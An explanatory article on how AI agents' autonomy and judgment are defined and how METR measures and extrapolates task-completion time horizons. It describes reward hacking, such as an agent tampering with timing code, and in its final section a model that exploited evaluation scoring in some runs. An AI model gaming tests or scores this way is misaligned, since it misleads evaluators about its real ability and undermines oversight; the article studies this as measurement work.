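# How fast AI agents are gaining autonomy, and whether they will match human contextual judgment

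## What do autonomy, execution and judgment mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. It can read a folder of files, change some of them, run a program to check the result and try again if the check fails, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Within a few years, agents have gone from finishing tasks that take a person minutes to ones that take hours or longer, and researchers disagree about what that growth means. Agents may be getting better at judgment, which includes weighing what matters in a situation, noticing when it changes and knowing when to stop. Or they may mostly be carrying out well-specified work more reliably. The dispute is hard to follow when words like "autonomy" have several meanings.

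Even "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that the model direct its own process and tool use. A fixed script that calls a language model at each step could arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's is more useful for thinking about judgment, since a fixed script leaves the model little to decide.

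### The model, the harness and the loop

In an everyday example, Dana, who manages a team of six, tells an office agent on Wednesday afternoon to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday. Omar, who prepared the figures, has just fallen ill and emailed Dana to say he will be out for the rest of the week, but she has not read the email.

The agent consists of a language model and a harness (some writers call it a scaffold), which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to work in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, and a calendar agent would work in much the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt from Dana's request, the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the agent's surroundings. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool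 call, for instance to look up six calendars for Friday. The model cannot open a calendar itself, so the harness does that, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then requests a room, then a new invitation, and so on. The run ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, such as "The meeting is now on Friday at ten" or a question to Dana.

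The model works only from what is in the prompt, so it can't use Omar's email unless the harness included it or the model called a tool to read the inbox. Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, so when a long Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, warn that this kind of compression can silently erase constraints the agent was working under.

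An agent's apparent good sense may therefore come from the harness rather than the model. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) divides an agent into four parts (the model, the harness, the tools and the environment) and treats each as a possible point of oversight. If Dana's harness blocks every invitation until she approves it, the agent will seem careful whatever the model is like. The same model also completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers.

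### Autonomy, capability and running time

Autonomy is the share of decisions in a piece of work that an agent makes without a person. Capability is how hard a task the agent can do, and running time is how long it works before it stops. An agent can be high on one of these and low on another, though people confuse them because they often rise together. If Dana's agent moves the meeting in twenty seconds without asking anyone, its autonomy is high even though the task is easy and the run is short. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool. They also describe the reverse, a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action.

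The time an agent spends working can differ greatly from its time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks it can complete by how long they take a human. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked after a user's instruction before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, meaning that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human that long. If the model ran faster, it would finish those tasks sooner, but its time horizon would stay the same.

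Running time is also a poor guide to autonomy, as Anthropic says. The longest runs lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits were driving part of the growth. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. These data come from one product, used overwhelmingly for programming, while its user base was growing fast, but they show that autonomy can rise while the model stays the same.

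A more direct measure is who made each decision. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). So users granted agents autonomy mostly in execution. This method doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

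Very long runs need the same care. Nijkamp and colleagues had an agent reproduce a published machine-learning result over ten days, with a person checking in once a day. The agent's context was reset 47 times. The agent escalated 25 matters, and the design reserved a class of decisions for the person throughout.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with a single agent, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, but Dana's meeting would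 also work as an example.

| Level | Dana's role | How the same agent moves the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Dana picks the new time herself; the agent lists free slots when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent checks calendars while Dana writes to the team; she can take over its part at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks Dana whether an early slot or full attendance matters more |
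| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the slot and drafts the invitation; Dana approves the sending |
| 5 | Observer | The agent moves the meeting; Dana can read the log or switch the agent off |

The rows differ in what the developer built and what Dana allowed, but the model is equally skilled in all of them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues, 2024) relies on this distinction when it scores an agent's autonomy from the code that orchestrates it, based on how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight it gets.

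Companies deliberately give agents less autonomy than they can handle. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system at ExxonMobil separately on what it can do and what it may do. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it capable of level 4 on their five-level scale, which means pursuing a goal without supervision of each step, but the company runs it at level 3, under supervision, because an unchecked repair job can corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could act at level 3, but the company lets it only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

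An agent's skill does matter if its level is measured by experiment. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", which runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs determines its level, and a weak agent will need more. So a report that an agent has moved from level 3 to level 4 could mean that the model improved, or that somebody changed a setting. If only the setting changed, the agent has to make choices that Dana used to make, but it is no better at making them. At level 4, for example, it must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

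### Execution and contextual judgment

Execution means carrying out a task whose goal and test of success are already fixed. Reading the six calendars, finding an hour when everyone is free, booking a room and sending the invitation are all execution, and a program could check each step. But Omar's calendar still shows him free on Friday, so Dana's agent can do every step perfectly and schedule a budget meeting that Omar, the person who knows the budget, will miss.

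Contextual judgment means deciding what matters in a particular situation, including recognising when facts have changed, when a rule does not fit, and when to ask or stop. Some philosophers set a higher standard. According to the University of Toronto's summary of his 2019 book, Brian Cantwell Smith calls what AI systems do "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. It would be hard to tell from a record of an agent's behaviour whether it meets that standard. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's conception is highly idealised and that, even if it is the right standard for intelligence, it gives unclear guidance on where to use AI. A less demanding definition, based on things an observer can look for, is enough for comparing agents with people at work.

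One of these is choosing the goal behind an instruction. Dana said "Friday", but presumably she wants a decision on the budget, and whether Friday still works for that depends on the deadline and on whether anyone can stand in for Omar. In a whitepaper described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage of MIT gives the example of a finance chief who tells an agent to "clear the queue" of seventeen open decisions late at night before an earnings call. An agent that clears it does what the finance chief asked for while tired, but may close off options that the same person, as a strategist, wanted to keep open.

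The agent also has to weigh conflicting considerations. Friday suits five people, but Omar's presence may matter more than theirs. Dana dislikes interruptions. Omar may not want his illness mentioned in an invitation to the whole team. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that guides the model's training, says that judgment handles unfamiliar cases and conflicting aims better than fixed rules do, though it makes behaviour harder to predict. A rule against holding any meeting with someone absent would have protected Dana this week, but it would also delay the next meeting because an optional guest was on holiday.

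The agent also has to notice changes in time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts eight reasons for holding back by when an agent could detect them. A missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes and inadequate tools are all visible from the request and the tool list. A tool failure, conflicting evidence or an emerging risk appears only during the run, as Omar's illness does if the agent happens to open the inbox. The order of actions therefore matters. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a traveller's flight, find that no suitable replacement exists and only then report a problem. Dana's agent would make the same mistake if it gave up Thursday's room before finding out that Friday wouldn't work.

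Part of knowing the limits of its knowledge is that an agent can distinguish the gaps it can fill itself from those only a person can fill. The agent can look up whether a room is free, but it has to ask Dana about Dana's preference for meeting without Omar or waiting for him. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests agents on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that only a person can resolve. Most of these gaps come to light only once the agent has started work.

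The remaining skill is knowing when to ask or stop, and an agent can do either too often or too rarely. Trinh and colleagues score it with the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps its questions resolve. With precision P and recall R, the score is 2PR/(P + R). An agent that resolves four gaps out of five but needs fifty questions to do it has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and a score of 14.5%. Liu and colleagues also penalize one-sided behavior, by pairing each task with a near-copy that contains one reason to hold back. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

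Asking and stopping are the easiest parts of judgment to test, because a test designer can deliberately leave a gap in the task. Weighing conflicts is harder to score because sensible people may disagree on the answer. The boundary between judgment and execution also depends on the instructions. If Dana had written "check your inbox first, and ask me if anyone essential is away", spotting Omar's email would have been almost routine. This is one reason gains in judgment are hard to separate from gains in execution.

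The boundary matters for training too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. The method is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and with little compute. Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass-or-fail score becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

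### Which humans, and what do they know?

Some people would also handle Dana's request badly. An assistant who had worked with the team for five years would know that the budget meeting is pointless without Omar. A temp on their first day, with only the same calendars to go on, would quite likely book Friday at ten.

The Claude Code sessions show a similar spread among the people directing the agent. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce counted as an expert. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The expertise and success ratings both came from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link between them. Most of the difference was between novices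 and everyone else, so the result of comparing agents with "humans" could vary considerably with the share of novices in the group.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people doing the same task under the same conditions as the agent. When the task requires judgment, those conditions are hard to match. If the five-year assistant competes with an agent that has seen two lines of instructions, the result largely reflects what each was told. If the agent has Dana's whole mailbox and competes with the temp, the comparison favors the agent. "The human level" means little unless someone specifies which people were measured, how well they knew the work, what information they had and how long they had to think.

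## How is the length of task an agent can complete measured?

METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes skilled professionals who know nothing about the project. They generally get the same instructions as the agent and work as fast as they can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure partly because benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and scores on one are hard to compare with scores on its successor. Using human working time as a common unit, the paper could put GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of two seconds, on the same chart as o3 (2025), with a horizon of 110 minutes.

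The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from one table of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues instead measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This is useful only if agents also tend to fail at the tasks that take people longest, which they generally do. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate.

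### Choosing the tasks and timing people

One task in the original suite is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so whoever attempts the task has to infer them from example files. People took 56 minutes to complete it. Like every task in that suite, it is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

METR also wants each task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem, so the later steps make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

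The first suite had 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 of them for the suite, each a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds, because early models could do nothing longer. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026).

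Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The details below describe how METR applied the method to the two earlier suites.

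To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

METR discards failed human attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. A lead author of the method estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

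Leaving out people's failed attempts is more debatable. The same author defends it, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but concedes that a failed five-hour attempt could also be evidence that the task takes more than five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's figure instead.

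### Running the agent

METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, to choose a harness that suits it and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. The agent then attempts each task in the main set several times, with no memory of earlier attempts and with limits on running time and the amount of text it can process. The original paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's current procedure uses six.

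METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only these two outcomes, such as writing a script that either converts data correctly or doesn't. Others produce a score, such as how much faster a program runs, so METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. For most of these tasks, the pass mark is the target that the human testers were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score that professionals achieved in seven to nine hours, about a working day.

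When tasks are scored automatically, an agent can get a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. An agent told to speed up a program could tamper with the code that measures the running time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change a score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

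### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a set of passes and failures for each agent. It fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need for a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, whatever the value of b. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the agent's results. The fit gives less weight to tasks with many similar tasks in the suite, so sixteen variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

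GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is long out of date and is used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. METR put its 50% horizon at 137 minutes (2 hours 17 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, copies both figures from METR's report. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. The logarithms differ by 2.454, so b is about 0.565. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and log₂ 137 − log₂ 480 is about −1.81. The formula then gives a success chance of 1/(1 + exp(1.02)), or about 26%.

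The same calculation works for any length. These five example tasks come from the original suite:

| Human time | Example task | Predicted success for GPT-5 at this length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | Over 99% |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 98% |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 90% |
| 56 minutes | Infer conversion rules from examples and write the script | 67% |
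| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster | 26% |

The percentages are averages over tasks of each length, so GPT-5's actual results on these five tasks could be quite different. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so success declines gradually, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

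The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks but no better on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter and may cross 80% at a shorter length, even though the model hasn't got worse at any task.

The method does not work at higher reliability levels. GPT-5's curve crosses 99% at about half a minute, but that figure is an artefact of the formula. METR's lead author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

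Even the 50% figure is rough. METR repeats the analysis thousands of times on random resamples of the tasks and runs to see how much the estimate varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, the first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lead author admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates because models largely share the same errors. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimate.

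### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

Even at an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that the runs all passed or all failed for 83% of the pairings of a model with a task. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Rerunning an agent that has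 failed a two-hour task is therefore unlikely to help much. It would help far more to know beforehand whether the task was one the agent could do reliably, but the horizon doesn't provide that information.

The curve also doesn't show how failures come about, because it doesn't track an agent's progress through a task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, which would give it a half-life, like a radioactive atom. He later concluded that the chance probably falls as the task goes on, which might suggest that agents become more reliable as they work.

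Zhao shows that the curve can't establish that an agent's risk of failure per minute falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks will then be on low-risk ones, so the pooled curve flattens just as it would if the risk fell during each task. Zhao proves that a logistic curve is compatible with constant, rising or falling risk within tasks whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with all three.

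Repeated runs of the same task can narrow this down, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with two open models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check one by one. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to handle. The experiments used only one synthetic task, but they suggest that a long task can be harder from the start.

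A horizon is also a poor guide to how much of a job an agent could take over. Some work is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR's lead author says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. The agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. Agents do worse when the work is messier or the grading is stricter.

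### The newcomer as yardstick

METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An experienced colleague would often be much quicker. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, two hours of a contractor's work corresponds to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

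Using newcomers keeps the comparison fair, since the agent has no history with the project either. But judgment draws on much of what the maintainer knows, including past conversations, fixes that somebody tried and abandoned, and which stated requirements people actually care about. An agent that matches the contractors has matched people who also lacked this knowledge.

The tasks also remove many of the occasions for judgment, because their designers have already defined success and provided everything needed. Some judgment remains, since a person debugging a complex system still has to decide which lead to follow and when to give up on it. But as of January 2026, METR had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a human, so knowing when to consult someone would not have improved an agent's results.

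The lead author points out that very long horizons are hard to interpret because most projects that take people months require collaboration, while every task in the suite was self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that an agent could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none, and the tests could not distinguish between the two.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

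Every figure so far concerns software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual abilities were poor. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only one to three minutes for this kind of work. The lead author estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These gaps may well have changed since, but METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

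Sometimes a task's length doesn't predict how difficult it is for an agent. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of real freelance programming jobs with known payments. Jobs that pay more should generally take longer, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and METR's lead author still doesn't know why.

Length may be an especially poor measure of difficulty for contextual judgment, because the hard part often takes very little time. Dana's assistant of five years would need about a second to see that a budget meeting without Omar is pointless. Because METR's method counts only successful attempts, this would be one of the shortest tasks in the suite, even if many temps had failed it by booking Friday at ten.

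## How fast is that length growing, and how far can the trend be trusted?

In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. By November 2026 its estimate had fallen to 3.6 months. A horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the first pace and tenfold at the second. Most checks that researchers have run since then leave the estimated growth rate roughly unchanged. The horizon estimates for individual models are much less reliable, especially for the newest ones.

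To calculate a doubling time, METR plots horizon against release date for the models that had the longest horizon when they came out. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height and steady doubling looks like a straight line. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by one doubling.

### From seven months to under four

The seven-month figure covers models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the earlier dataset, using the enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different harness, so it kept their old horizons when it refitted the long-run trend. The slope was unchanged, at one doubling every 196 days. (METR calls this seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.) Among recent models,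 however, growth was faster on the new suite.

| Suite and models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite, models since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| Original suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 suite, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
| Original suite, models since 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10 times |
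| January 2026 suite, models since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 2.1–4.9 months (about 64–149 days) | 10 times |

The two estimates of growth since 2023 use mostly the same models, and the faster growth came from revised horizons for individual models. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It had also switched to new testing software, which made little difference on average but could change the result for a single model. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 minutes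 with the new.

Revising the task suite shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, even though the models tested were mostly the same. Small differences between published doubling times could therefore reflect the choice of tasks rather than how fast AI agents are improving.

Growth since 2023 seems faster than the long-run average. The interval for the long-run doubling time starts at 162 days, and the interval for models since 2023 on the newer suite ends at 161, so the two don't overlap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, already saw signs of this in August 2025, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

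It is much less clear whether growth is still speeding up. The November interval covers most of the January one, so the two estimates could easily describe the same pace. If anything, 3.6 months is slower than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024, but the 89-day figure comes from a short period with few models, and *Time Horizon 1.1* gives no interval for it.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of what companies spend on computing. A company can quickly multiply its spending on one kind of training while that spending is small, but not once it takes up much of the budget. The November estimate shows no clear sign of a slowdown, though its interval is too wide to rule out a mild one.

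### Extrapolating from a work week

Kinniment and colleagues based the November estimate on a suite with much longer tasks, the longest of which would take a person about 200 hours. By then, the best models' horizons had reached about 40 hours, or a work week. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one of these models, according to Faisal (2026), who relays reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

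The doubling time can be checked without fitting a curve. About a year earlier, the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at around five hours. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, so each took about four months. This estimate is rough because it mixes results from two suites, but it agrees with the published figure and not with a doubling time of seven months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend would have put the best horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

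The same arithmetic can run forwards. The number of doublings between 40 hours and the suite's longest tasks is

log₂(200/40) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3

An agent would need 2.3 doublings to have even odds of completing software tasks that take a skilled newcomer five full working weeks. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take about eight months from the update's publication in November 2026, until July 2027, which is also the date Kinniment and colleagues give. At the fast end of the interval (2.1 months per doubling), they would take about five months, until April 2027, and at the slow end (4.9 months), about 11 months, until October 2027.

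These dates are fairly close together because the extrapolation is short. Extending it to 2,000 hours, about a working year, requires 5.6 doublings. The central estimate is then 20 months, with a range of 12 to 28. The spread has grown from six months to 16, even without allowing for the possibility that the trend itself changes.

An error in the starting point also shifts the forecast, but by the same amount for every target length. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, reaching either 200 or 2,000 hours would take one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months.

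None of this arithmetic applies directly to everyday work, partly because the horizon is measured at a 50% chance of success on tasks with clear instructions. Naam (2026) also calculates, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are dozens of times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's internal records.

### What happens when the hard tasks run out

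If the trend continues, July 2027 is also roughly when the November suite would become saturated, meaning it would have too few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. The previous suite became saturated within a few months of its release.

Cotra reports a measured horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is a bit less than half the estimate, while the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. This asymmetry is typical of saturation. Opus 4.6 did well enough on the suite's many tasks of a few hours to rule out a very short horizon. But no task was longer than 30 hours, so there was hardly any evidence to rule out a very long one.

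The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra writes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, which leaves five it never solved. METR resamples the tasks to calculate the interval, and a resample that happens to leave out most of the hard ones will produce an extremely long horizon.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was below this limit, but its interval extended far above it.

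The choice of formula also starts to matter when a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In March 2026 METR tried several reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve, and some of them cut the 50% horizons of recent models by as much as 35%. The 80% horizons went up, in some cases doubling.

In one experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real results, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. Under a logistic curve, such failures are nearly impossible for a strong model unless success declines very gradually with task length, so the curve that best fit the real results was shallow. A shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and with no tasks above 30 hours, there was little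 data to make it fall sooner. Without the easy failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

When a model nearly saturates the task suite, its measured horizon can also depend on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the public machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had never solved.

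This looks suspicious, since Anthropic could have trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at optimisation problems in general. METR's explanation is that a small number of tasks can have a large effect. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) had raised a similar concern a few months earlier. It counted only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were, and pointed out that their topics were public. A company could therefore raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

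METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of formula, often amounting to a factor of two in each direction. The longer tasks in the November suite help, but only for a limited time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a suite whose longest task is twice as long stays useful for another 3.6 months.

### The model that cheated

All of these uncertainties are small compared with the uncertainty about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited the scoring in some of its runs, and its 50% horizon is about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores those runs. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the usual pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

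An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, which lowers the estimate, count it as a success, which raises it, or leave it out. Each choice has a problem. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure is the natural choice for someone who wants to know whether the agent is reliable, since the work didn't get done. But the agent might have completed the task honestly if the loophole had been closed, so a failure may understate its ability. Leaving out cheating runs only works if they resemble the other runs, and agents may well cheat more often on tasks they find hard.

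Even the order of the models depends on the answer. At 11 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6. At 71 hours, it would be well ahead of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra, although the Astra figure comes from a later suite. Both of the higher values are far beyond the 30-hour limit of the January 2026 suite, and the highest exceeds even the longest tasks in the November suite, so they depend heavily on the tail of a fitted curve.

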